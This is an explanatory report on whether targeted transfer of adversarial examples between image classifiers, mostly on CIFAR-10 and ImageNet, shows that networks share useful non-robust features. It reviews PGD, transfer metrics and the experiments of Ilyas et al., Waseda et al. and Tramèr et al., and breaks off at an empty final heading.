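# Targeted transfer as evidence that neural networks share non-robust features

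## What are targeted transfer and non-robust features?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases are photographs. In a 2014 example from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a faint pattern added to a picture of a panda makes a neural network classify it as a gibbon, although a person notices no change. An attacker can also choose the wrong answer in advance, and a picture altered to get that answer from one network sometimes gets the same answer from a second network that wasn't used to make the picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this happens because networks trained on the same task learn many of the same faint patterns, which people cannot see but which help predict the right class in ordinary photographs.

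### Classifiers, small changes and PGD

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Many of the experiments on this question use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as dog, frog and airplane. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The classifier is a neural network with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Two networks with the same design and training pictures end up with different weights if they start from different random ones.

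Researchers set a limit, written ε, on how far an altered picture may be from the original, and they measure that distance in one of two ways. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which allows a change of about 2.3 steps in each of an image's 3,072 values, or larger changes to a few pixels. Changing every value by eight steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well above the 0.5 limit. Limits also vary between papers that use the same measure. Nakkiran's (2019) reply to Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used an L2 limit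 of 2.5, five times theirs.

With a limit in place, the central term has an exact meaning. Take a classifier f, a picture x and a wrong class c chosen beforehand. A targeted adversarial example is a picture x′ that satisfies two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = c

If c is "airplane" and the network calls the altered dog a frog, the attempt has failed, even though the network is wrong.

The standard method for finding such pictures is projected gradient descent (PGD). In training, the pictures stay fixed and the weights change; in PGD, the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The procedure begins at x, or at a random point close to it. It first computes the gradient of the loss for class c with respect to every pixel value, which gives, for each value, the direction of change that would make c more probable. It then moves every value a small distance α in that direction. If the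 new picture breaks the limit, PGD replaces it with the nearest picture that respects it, which for an L-infinity limit means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε. This last operation is the projection, written Π below. Then the cycle starts again from the new picture:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ, c)) )

In his L-infinity experiments, Nakkiran used ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten rounds. A pixel value that moves in the same direction every round reaches the limit after four rounds, and the other six allow values to reverse direction as the gradient changes. The L2 version follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of only its sign. Ilyas and colleagues took 100 such steps of length 0.1 within their limit of 0.5.

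PGD's reputation comes largely from the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They studied the untargeted form, which raises the loss of the true class and counts any misclassification as a success. They restarted the attack on individual images from 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit, and the final loss values were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Basic PGD takes every gradient from a single network, and no step favours perturbations that also work on other networks, so any transfer happens without the attacker designing for it.

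### Transfer between networks

The source model is the network an attacker uses to compute a perturbation. A receiving model is a separately trained network that then receives the perturbed picture, with no further adjustment. It may differ from the source model only in its random starting weights, or it may have a different architecture or have been trained on a different sample of pictures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, call the source the "surrogate model" and the receiver the "victim model". Other papers call the receiver the "target model", which can be confusing because "target" there doesn't refer to the target class.

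Transfer comes in two grades. In untargeted transfer the receiving model gives any wrong class. In targeted transfer it gives the class that the attacker chose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, write both as simple proportions. For a receiving model g and N altered pictures:

untargeted transfer rate = (number of pictures with g(x′) ≠ y) / N

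targeted transfer rate = (number of pictures with g(x′) = c) / N

where y is the true class. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pictures of cats so that the source model calls all of them dogs. The receiving model still classifies 60 as cats, calls 25 dogs and scatters 15 over other classes. The untargeted rate is 40% and the targeted rate 25%. On the same pictures the targeted rate can never be the higher of the two, since every dog in this example is also an error.

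Published figures are harder to compare than these formulas suggest. The untargeted formula also counts pictures that the receiving model would have misclassified without any perturbation, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues keep only pictures that every compared model classifies correctly before the attack. Receiving models also differ in how easily a direct attack fools them. Where that matters, the same researchers divide the transfer rate by the success rate of an attack computed on the receiving model itself. Untargeted rates also often come from pictures made without a chosen class. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, untargeted attacks run for 10 rounds and targeted ones for 300, so the two rates describe different sets of pictures.

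### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an input and returns a real number. This is broader than the everyday sense, in which the features of a cat picture are things like the ears or the tail. A measure of how furry the picture looks would qualify, and so would a weighted sum of pixel values that has no meaning to people. Their definitions are for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and they rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

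A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

E is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data. The average is positive when the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. If the two classes are equally common, the average is the correlation between the feature and the label.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

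Here δ ranges over all allowed perturbations of x, and "inf" is the lowest value that any of them can produce. An attacker can choose a different perturbation for each picture, so the average is taken over each picture's worst case. A feature that still correlates with the label under these perturbations is called a robust feature.

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Its worst-case average is therefore negative, so small perturbations can make the feature indicate the wrong class.

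An invented task shows how this can happen. Each input is a list of 10,001 numbers. The first number equals the label, and each of the other 10,000 equals 0.01 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of these noisy numbers barely predicts the label, but averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label about 84% of the time. After rescaling, the average has a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker changes every number by up to 0.02, which is tiny compared with the noise, the usefulness of the first number falls only from 1 to 0.98. The average shifts by the full 0.02, twice the size of its signal, so its usefulness falls from 0.71 to −0.71. The first number is therefore a robust feature, and the average is a useful non-robust one. With a limit of 0.005, the attacker could only reduce the average's usefulness to 0.35, and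 it would count as robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the chosen limit as well as the data.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total decides the class. In a deep network, the features are the values in the last hidden layer, just before the output. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using whatever predicts the label, whether or not it would survive an attack. A network trained on the invented task may therefore put weight on the average as well as on the first number. Adversarial training, the defence that Mądry and colleagues built on PGD, penalises reliance on features that a perturbation can flip. At each step, it perturbs the training pictures to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed pictures correctly.

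*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) still uses these definitions and extends them to many classes by letting a feature return one number per class and averaging the number for the true class. Goh (2019, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*) found a flaw in the definitions, and Nakkiran considers them vacuous.

### Two worlds

The title of the 2019 paper can be read as an either-or claim, and according to Nakkiran many people took it to mean that adversarial examples are features and never bugs. In the discussion that the online journal *Distill* published that August, both sides used a pair of pictures from the paper's authors.

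In World 1, adversarial perturbations exploit directions that are irrelevant to the task. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply by the same six researchers, illustrates this with a classifier that puts a large weight on a quantity with no predictive value for natural images. An attacker can raise that quantity slightly to get one class and lower it slightly to get the other. The weight is a defect, or "bug", of that one classifier. There is no particular reason for a separately trained network to share it, let alone attach it to the same class. World 1 therefore predicts many model-specific adversarial examples, which fool only their source model. It gives no reason to expect the chosen class to carry over to another network, although this could happen if two networks with similar training had acquired the same defect.

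In World 2, perturbations flip features that help to classify ordinary images. A perturbation that makes the source model classify a dog as a cat therefore involves features that distinguish cats from dogs in the data. In Nakkiran's example, airplanes usually appear against a blue background, so following the gradient from "dog" towards "airplane" may tint the picture blue. World 2 predicts targeted transfer because any other network that has learned to associate the same feature with the same class, and gives it enough weight, should shift its prediction towards that class.

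Both worlds can be real at once, and Nakkiran argues that they are. Crawford and colleagues suspect a continuous spectrum between the two kinds of adversarial example. The original 2019 paper did not claim that World 2 is the only explanation, and a footnote allowed for other causes of adversarial vulnerability. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues state that World 1 alone does not account for the evidence and that World 2 "must be taken into account". Their main evidence was that networks trained only on adversarial examples, each labelled with its chosen wrong class, classified ordinary pictures far better than chance. They accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs, citing, for instance, earlier work proving that such examples can arise from overfitting to a finite sample. They also do not hold the dataset solely responsible. Data may contain a useful non-robust feature that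 only some architectures can learn, so two networks trained on the same pictures may not share it.

A perturbation computed on one network can make a separately trained network predict the same chosen wrong class. This report examines the claim that it happens because both networks rely on the same useful non-robust features.

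## Why would agreement on the target class point to shared features?

When a targeted attack carries over to another network, it "suggests that the two networks rely on similar information for classification", write Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, and that both use the information in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues had reasoned in the opposite direction, from shared non-robust features to transfer. Other hypotheses might predict transfer too. Getting from an observed transfer to shared features takes four premises, where c is the class the attacker chose:

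1. To make the source model answer c, a small perturbation must change some feature that the source model uses to tell c from the true class.
2. The receiving model answers c on the same pictures more often than coincidence would produce.
3. The receiving model does so because the perturbation changes a feature that it also uses to tell c from the true class.
4. Two separately trained networks use the same feature in the same way because that feature predicts the class in ordinary pictures.

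If all four hold, the networks share useful non-robust features.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, because the source model's answer could not have changed from dog to frog unless some number inside the model had changed, and any such number counts as a feature. The premise would be just as true of a defect found only in one network, so it does little to support the conclusion.

### From any wrong class to one wrong class

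Untargeted transfer would be weak evidence for shared features. A classifier returns the class with the highest score, so an untargeted attack on a dog picture transfers if "dog" loses first place in both models. A perturbation could cause this by weakening the evidence for dog without adding evidence for any other class. Or dog may have been barely ahead in both models, so that many unrelated changes would be enough to change the prediction.

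Targeted transfer requires more than untargeted transfer because the chosen class must outscore all nine others on CIFAR-10, or all 999 others on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), in a model whose gradients the attacker never used. It succeeds far less often than untargeted transfer on ImageNet, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021).

### How often coincidence would produce a match

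Premise 2 requires an estimate of how often the receiving model would choose the attacker's target class by coincidence. If the model's answer had no connection with the target, a target drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would match the answer about 0.1% of the time. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so if errors fell evenly on them, about 11% of errors would match the target. A targeted transfer rate is a share of all perturbed pictures, so a receiving model that errs on 30% of the pictures would reach a targeted rate of only 3.3% by coincidence. By comparison, Nakkiran's standard PGD examples reached their target class in a freshly trained CIFAR-10 network 52.1% of the time under his L-infinity limit and 82.5% under his L2 limit.

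A network's errors are not spread evenly across classes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 images of random noise and counted every confident answer as a false positive. Of these false positives, 49.7% were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". An attacker who always chose "frog" as the target might therefore record many successes just because the network tends to answer "frog" when an image is strange.

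Drawing the target at random removes most of this problem. Suppose a receiving model labels every picture it gets wrong as "frog". If the attacker picks one of the nine wrong classes at random for each non-frog picture, the model will still match the target on 11% of its errors. Springer and colleagues used a stricter design on ImageNet. They took 1,000 pictures, each from a different class, and assigned targets so that every class was the target of exactly one picture. A model that gave every picture the same label would match only one of the 1,000 targets. They also recorded how often each receiving model gave the target class to the unperturbed pictures, which is a more direct baseline than a calculated one.

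Uneven errors matter more when the attacker hasn't chosen a target. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and gave them to a much simpler classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, the simple classifier gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, a design that responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. In their noise test on MNIST, 45.3% of the deep network's false positives were "5" and none were "8". Two models with that distribution of errors and nothing else in common would agree on at least 24% of their errors. The 84.6% should therefore be compared with a figure somewhere above 24%, rather than the 11% expected from evenly spread errors, but the gap is still large.

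### A dog, a cat and a frog

Even if we rule out coincidence, neither shared features nor a shared answer guarantees the other. A small example with made-up numbers shows why.

Three models give the same dog picture the same scores: 1 for dog, 0.1 for cat and 0 for frog. Each model has two hidden coordinates, which are numbers it computes from the picture before the final scores. One tends to be high for dogs and contributes to the dog score, and the other tends to be high for frogs and contributes to the frog score. A perturbation lowers the dog coordinate by 0.2 and raises the frog coordinate by 0.2. The models differ only in how heavily they weight these coordinates.

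| Model | Dog | Cat | Frog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, before the perturbation | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | dog |
| A: weights both coordinates by 10 | −1 | 0.1 | 2 | frog |
| B: weights only the dog coordinate, by 10 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | cat |
| C: weights both coordinates by 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | dog |

If an attacker computed this perturbation on model A with "frog" as the target, the attack would fail on models B and C. Yet model C uses the same two features as A, only less strongly, and model B uses one of them. So models can share features even when a perturbation fails to transfer or produces a different wrong answer. This is why Ilyas and colleagues required the second classifier both to have the features and to use them "in a similar manner."

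Once a larger perturbation moves each of the two coordinates by more than 0.25, C also outputs "frog". B still outputs "cat" however large the perturbation is, because its frog score stays at 0.

The example also shows a gap in premise 3. Suppose the attacker wants model A to output "cat". Lowering the dog coordinate by 0.2 is enough, since the dog score drops to −1 and the cat score, at 0.1, becomes the highest. Model B also outputs "cat". This counts as a targeted success, although the perturbation contains no evidence for cats and the feature the models share here is a feature of dogs. So when the target was already the runner-up in both models, a targeted success is poor evidence that they share features of the target class. Choosing targets at random helps again, since most of them will be classes with low scores on the original picture.

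A proof in the supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) shows that two classifiers can use the same features but respond very differently to an attack because they weight those features differently. In one worked case, the task has two classes and 1,000 weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. One linear classifier weights the features from 1 up to 1,000, and the other weights them from 1,000 down to 1. Both are more than 99% accurate. When an attacker reverses the correlation of the first 500 features, the first classifier stays more than 90% accurate because it depends mostly on the other 500, while the second falls below 10%.

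### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Real networks produce all three outcomes in the table. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) counted them separately in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They kept only pictures that both models classify correctly before the attack and that fool the source model after it. They call the receiving model "unfooled" if it still gives the true class. It makes a "same mistake" if it gives the source model's wrong class, and a "different mistake" if it gives any other wrong class.

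They ran untargeted attacks, and targeted attacks with random targets, on three ten-class image datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and STL-10 (larger photographs). Most of the receiving models' errors were same mistakes. Across receiving models, the rate of same mistakes also had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall error rate. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because same mistakes make up most of the total, but their share of the errors is informative in itself.

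The rate at which two networks make the same mistake depends heavily on the denominator. Waseda and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures using ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, as the source and VGG-16, an older design, as the receiver. The targeted PGD attack fooled ResNet-18 on 4,586 of them. VGG-16 still gave the true class on 3,910 of those, made the same mistake on 426 and made a different mistake on 250. Same mistakes were therefore only 9% of the pictures that fooled ResNet-18, but 63% of VGG-16's errors, almost six times the 11% expected if its wrong answers were unrelated to ResNet-18's. So when the perturbation changed VGG-16's answer, it usually pushed it towards the same class as ResNet-18, which supports premise 2. The 3,910 pictures that VGG-16 still classified correctly don't count against that premise, for the same reason that model C doesn't.

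With more classes, two models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. The researchers repeated the test on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, where about 1% of errors would match by chance. Between the same two model designs, same mistakes made up 9.4% of errors when the targeted attack used a single gradient step and 6.0% when it used PGD. Both figures are well above 1%, but more than 90% of errors still went to a class other than the source model's. Untargeted attacks produced same mistakes much more often, and their different mistakes tended to stay within one manufacturer, such as one Boeing taken for another. Waseda and colleagues suggest that targeting an arbitrary class forces the perturbation to use patterns that only the source model responds to, but they say the difference between the two kinds of attack is not fully understood.

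Different mistakes also occur between nearly identical networks. On STL-10, they made up around 20% of outcomes under a single-step targeted attack even when both networks had the same design and starting weights and differed only through random elements of training, such as image order. A larger perturbation increased same mistakes but left the rate of different mistakes level or raised it. Models B and C behave this way because a larger perturbation moves a network that uses the relevant feature weakly to the target class, but not a network that doesn't use the feature.

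Two networks can make different mistakes on the same perturbed picture. Waseda and colleagues explain this by supposing that one perturbation can carry features of two wrong classes, and that each network responds more to a different one. To test this, they built pictures that one network classified as one random class and a second network classified as another. They labelled the whole set once with the first network's classes and once with the second's, trained new networks on each version, and tested them on ordinary pictures. With ResNet-18 and VGG-16 as the original pair on CIFAR-10, a new ResNet-18 reached 51.3% accuracy with the first labels, against 10% for guessing. A new VGG-16 reached 53.9% with the first labels and 71.0% with the second. The same pictures evidently contained learnable patterns for both classes.

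One result in that experiment fits less well. With the second labels, the new ResNet-18 scored 10.2% on 10,000 test pictures, which is indistinguishable from guessing, although Waseda and colleagues count it as above chance. A simple mismatch between the two designs can't be the whole reason, because for a pair of VGG-16 networks, a new ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with one set of labels and 11.0% with the other. The experiment also put two classes into the pictures on purpose, so it shows that a perturbation can carry both, but not how often an ordinary attack does so. Model B gave a different wrong answer without any cat feature present, and some different mistakes in practice may arise that way. Waseda and colleagues do not attribute every mistake, same or different, to non-robust features.

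A further test bears more directly on premise 3. If same mistakes come from features that several networks use, then perturbations restricted to those features should produce more same mistakes. The researchers computed new perturbations jointly on ResNet-18 and a third design, DenseNet-121, keeping the same targets. VGG-16's same mistakes rose from 426 to 842, and its different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. The new perturbations also failed to fool ResNet-18 on 1,988 pictures, up from 414. We would expect this if the joint attack had dropped patterns that only ResNet-18 uses. The test does not show that the remaining patterns are useful for classifying ordinary pictures, since networks could also share a useless pattern.

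### Overlapping adversarial directions

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) explained transfer geometrically, two years before the features account. A picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and a model's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes. From any picture, only some directions reach the boundary within the perturbation limit. If two models have many such directions, some are likely to coincide, and a perturbation along a shared direction fools both models.

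To count the directions, Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the source model's loss enough to cause an error. The gradient is the most efficient direction, and a perturbation at an angle to it keeps a fraction α of its effect. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each keep that much. If a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to cause an error, up to 25 such directions can exist. On MNIST, with two fully connected networks, they found an average of about 44 directions that fooled the source model, and about 25 of these also fooled the receiving model. Two convolutional networks shared fewer directions, with about 15 that fooled the source model and 2 that transferred.

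They also measured the distance between the models' boundaries. For a pair of MNIST networks, a perturbation reached the source model's boundary at an average L2 distance of 1.64, and the second model's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first along the same line. An attack allowed a perturbation of up to 5 would normally cross both. The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another class.

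These measurements all concern untargeted errors, so they locate the edge of the region where a model gives the true class but don't show which class lies beyond it. Waseda and colleagues mapped the regions beyond the edge for a few pictures and found that the borders between wrong classes can also lie in similar places in different models. They also found areas where models disagreed, even between two versions of one network separated by 20 passes through the training data.

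This geometric explanation mostly describes the same thing as shared features. If moving in some direction quickly lowers the dog score in two models, then some function that both models use changes quickly along that direction, and under the broad definition any such function is a feature. Tramèr and colleagues also found evidence that the overlap depends on what the models learn. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and single-step attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every picture, so that the pair had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The quadratic classifier can use this clue because it multiplies pixel values together, which the linear one can't do. After training on the altered pictures, both classifiers were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked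 on the other. The task was still the same, and the difference in learned features had removed the overlap.

Another experiment used a direction computed from the data alone, by subtracting the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3. Position along this direction is a useful feature by construction, since 3s tend to lie towards one end and 7s towards the other. Moving each digit towards the opposite class cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. A single predictive direction in the data therefore fooled several kinds of model, although a faint trace of the other digit was visible in some pictures.

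The geometric account leaves room for disagreement about premise 4, because two boundaries can lie close together along a direction that predicts nothing in ordinary pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks agree on a wrong class because they all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same training set. That classifier's weights are stable across different samples of the data because they generalise, which fits the idea of useful features well. But the linearity comes from how people design networks, and it determines how a model extends those weights to pictures unlike any in the training set.

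*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a more recent explanation of transfer that doesn't require the shared pattern to be useful. It starts from the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The stored features overlap, so activating one also partly activates others, and an attack can exploit this interference. Correlations in the training data constrain which features overlap, so two networks may arrive at similar arrangements. In artificial tasks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' arrangements became more similar. On this account, a perturbation could raise the frog score in both networks through the same accidental overlap, without containing anything that predicts frogs in real photographs. The networks would still share features, and the overlap would even come from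 the same data, but premise 4 would be false of the pattern that fooled them. A useful pattern and an accidental overlap could give identical transfer rates, so telling them apart requires testing separately whether the perturbations help a network classify ordinary pictures.

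## Can a network learn a task from relabelled adversarial examples alone?

A network can learn a task surprisingly well from relabelled adversarial examples alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures, about nine in ten of which had the wrong label. It then classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. By design, the only link between the training pictures and their labels was a perturbation too small for people to notice, which the researchers had computed on an earlier network. The new network could not have learned to classify ordinary pictures from patterns that have no predictive value in them, so the experiment tests premise 4 much more directly than a transfer rate does.

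### Building the two training sets

On CIFAR-10 the procedure is as follows.

1. Train a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on the 50,000 training pictures with their correct labels. This is the source model.
2. For each training picture, pick a target class t.
3. Run PGD on the picture until the source model answers t, with an L2 limit of 0.5 and 100 steps of length 0.1.
4. Save the altered picture with the label t, and leave out the original picture and its label.
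5. Train a new network on the saved pictures, starting from fresh random weights.
6. Test the new network on the 10,000 ordinary test pictures with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues picked the targets in two ways. For the random-target set, they drew t uniformly from all ten classes, including the true one, so about a tenth of the pictures keep a correct label. For the shifted-target set, they set t to the next class in the dataset's fixed order, so every dog gets the label "frog". The last class, truck, wraps around to the first, airplane.

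The training settings came from a search over learning rates, batch sizes, a drop in the learning rate during training, and data augmentation (random changes to the pictures, such as flips and crops). For CIFAR-10, the network trained on the random-target set used a learning rate of 0.01 with augmentation, and the one trained on the shifted-target set used 0.1 without it. Both used batches of 128 pictures, a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a tenfold drop in the learning rate.

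The second dataset was Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. The L2 limit was 3. For 224 by 224 pixel images, the usual size for ImageNet networks, that allows an average change of about 2 out of 255 in each colour value, slightly less than on CIFAR-10.

### Why the visible content can't help

In the random-target set, about 5,000 training pictures are labelled "frog", roughly 500 from each of the ten classes. The mix of ships, dogs, horses and other objects is about the same under every label, so a network that used only the visible objects would have nothing to learn. In the shifted-target set, all 5,000 "frog" pictures show dogs. The visible objects now predict the training labels perfectly, but a network that relies on them will classify every ordinary dog in the test as a frog. In both sets, the "frog" pictures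 carry perturbations that make the source model classify them as frogs.

Ilyas and colleagues expressed this as a condition on each feature's correlation with the new labels:

| Feature in ordinary pictures | Random-target set | Shifted-target set |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and non-robust | positive | positive |
| Useful and robust | about zero | negative |
| Not useful | about zero | any value |

A feature in the last row may correlate with the shifted labels, and the new network may learn it, but the feature can't raise accuracy on ordinary pictures, where it doesn't predict the label. The table gives the conditions the researchers aimed for, which real training sets meet only approximately because PGD acts on the features of one trained network.

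*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that a faint perturbation can outweigh the visible picture in a simple case. The proof assumes two classes, one hidden layer and training pictures that are nearly at right angles to one another. The network's decision boundary is linear under these conditions, and a simplified version of the paper's calculation shows how the perturbation can outweigh the picture.

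Write the true label of picture xₙ as yₙ and its target as tₙ, each either +1 or −1. Let m be the average of yₙxₙ over the N training pictures. If the classes are equally common, m is half the difference between the average pictures of the two classes. A linear classifier trained normally can score a new picture z by s(z) = ⟨m, z⟩, the sum of the products of matching pixel values, and answer with the sign of the score. The most effective perturbation of length ε moves each picture along m, forwards if the target is +1 and backwards if it is −1. Training a second classifier of the same kind on the altered pictures and their targets gives

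new score(z) = (1/N) Σ tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + (ε/‖m‖) · s(z)

The first term comes from the original pictures with their new labels. The second comes from the perturbations and equals the original classifier's score times a positive constant. Each perturbation has the same sign as its label, so all N contributions to the second term add up. With random targets, the contributions to the first term have random signs and mostly cancel. In the full theorem, for a test picture that weakly resembles all the training pictures, the first term is at most on the order of d/N and the second is on the order of d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values. With enough training pictures, the second term therefore determines the answer. The exceptions are test pictures that closely resemble a few training pictures and have little in common with the rest.

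With two classes, shifting the targets reverses every label, so tₙ = −yₙ. The first term becomes −s(z), and the new score is (ε/‖m‖ − 1) · s(z). The new classifier agrees with the original only if ε is larger than ‖m‖, half the distance between the two class averages. Under the same condition, an attacker can reverse the correlation between s and the true label, which makes s non-robust. If ε is smaller, s is a robust feature, and the new classifier gives the opposite answer from the original on every picture.

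With random targets, by contrast, a network can learn s at any ε given enough pictures, even if s is robust. The random-target set can therefore also teach a network some robust features, a problem known as leakage. Engstrom and colleagues gave this as a primary reason for designing the shifted-target set. The perturbation can reverse only some of a real network's many features. In the shifted-target set, these compete with the rest, and test accuracy depends on which group the new network relies on more. Kumano and colleagues' proof covers random labels, but for reversed labels they also had to assume that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features.

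### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The networks trained on relabelled pictures are much less accurate than normally trained networks, but all of them score far above chance, including those trained on the shifted-target sets.

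The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than those for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equal in size. Restricted ImageNet has nine very unequal classes. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 underlying ImageNet classes, and frogs for only three. If each underlying class supplies the same number of test pictures, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%, not far below 64.4%. But neither relabelled set would train a network to do this. Labels in the random-target set are spread evenly over the nine classes, and in the shifted-target set all the dogs have the label of the class after dog. The new network must therefore have learned to recognise dogs from something other than their frequency. Even so, accuracy on dogs dominates the total, so the total is a poor guide to how well the network recognises frogs or crabs.

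Engstrom and colleagues argue that the experiment would have failed in World 1. If the perturbations exploited only a defect of the source model, a new network trained on them would learn to depend on that defect. It could then fit its training set well and still do no better than guessing on ordinary pictures. The actual accuracies imply that at least part of what PGD adds also predicts the class in ordinary pictures. They are therefore also evidence that accidental overlap between stored features doesn't fully explain these perturbations. But the result is an aggregate over 50,000 pictures, and some perturbations may contain little or no useful signal. How the signal gets into the training set is also disputed, because in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on mislabelled pictures without perturbations and it reached 49.7% accuracy.

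The shifted-target result also counters Goh's objection to the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Goh constructed a feature by adding a useful robust quantity to a useless non-robust one. The sum meets the definition because it correlates with the label and a small perturbation can reverse it, but the part that reverses predicts nothing. If all non-robust features were such mixtures, PGD would flip only the useless part. The useful part of a dog picture relabelled "frog" would still indicate "dog", and the new network would learn to classify dogs as frogs. An accuracy of 43.7% would then be very hard to explain.

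Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test pictures for years, so their training settings may have become tuned to them. To address this concern, Ilyas and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with a slightly different mix of pictures, built by Benjamin Recht and colleagues. The network trained on the random-target set reached 55%, about eight points lower than before, and the one trained on the shifted-target set reached 44%, practically the same as before. Recht and colleagues had found a linear relationship between models' accuracy on the old test set and on the new one, and both networks did better on the new set than that relationship predicts.

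### Using a robust source model

In the most informative control, Ilyas and colleagues changed only the source model, rebuilding both CIFAR-10 sets with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. This network classifies 90.8% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 70.9% when an attacker perturbs them within the same L2 limit of 0.5, so on most pictures PGD can't make it predict t. In the shifted-target set, the labels and the pictures before perturbation are the same as in the original experiment, so any difference in the result must come from the perturbations.

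They also measured shifted-label accuracy, which counts "frog" as the correct label for a test picture of a dog. A network that learned only from visible content in the shifted-target set would score high on this measure and low on ordinary accuracy.

| Source model | Random-target set, accuracy | Shifted-target set, accuracy | Shifted-target set, shifted-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
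| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With the robust source, the new network learned that dogs are "frogs" and birds are "cats", as a person would have from the shifted-target set. With the standard source, it gave the true class almost three times as often as the shifted one. Visible content still had some influence, since the shifted class was by far the most common wrong answer. The true and shifted classes together made up 59.9% of the answers, leaving an average of about 5% for each of the other eight classes.

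The 25.2% in the table is well above chance, although the source model was robust. Leakage may explain this, since a robust model's gradient can add small amounts of a robust feature, and with random targets no signal opposes them. The networks trained on robust-source sets also lost accuracy as training went on, so their best accuracy was higher than the last-iteration figure in the table. Ilyas and colleagues could not choose a stopping point in the usual way, because that requires held-out pictures with true labels, and pictures held out from a relabelled set have the wrong labels too.

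### Learning the signal and using it in normal training

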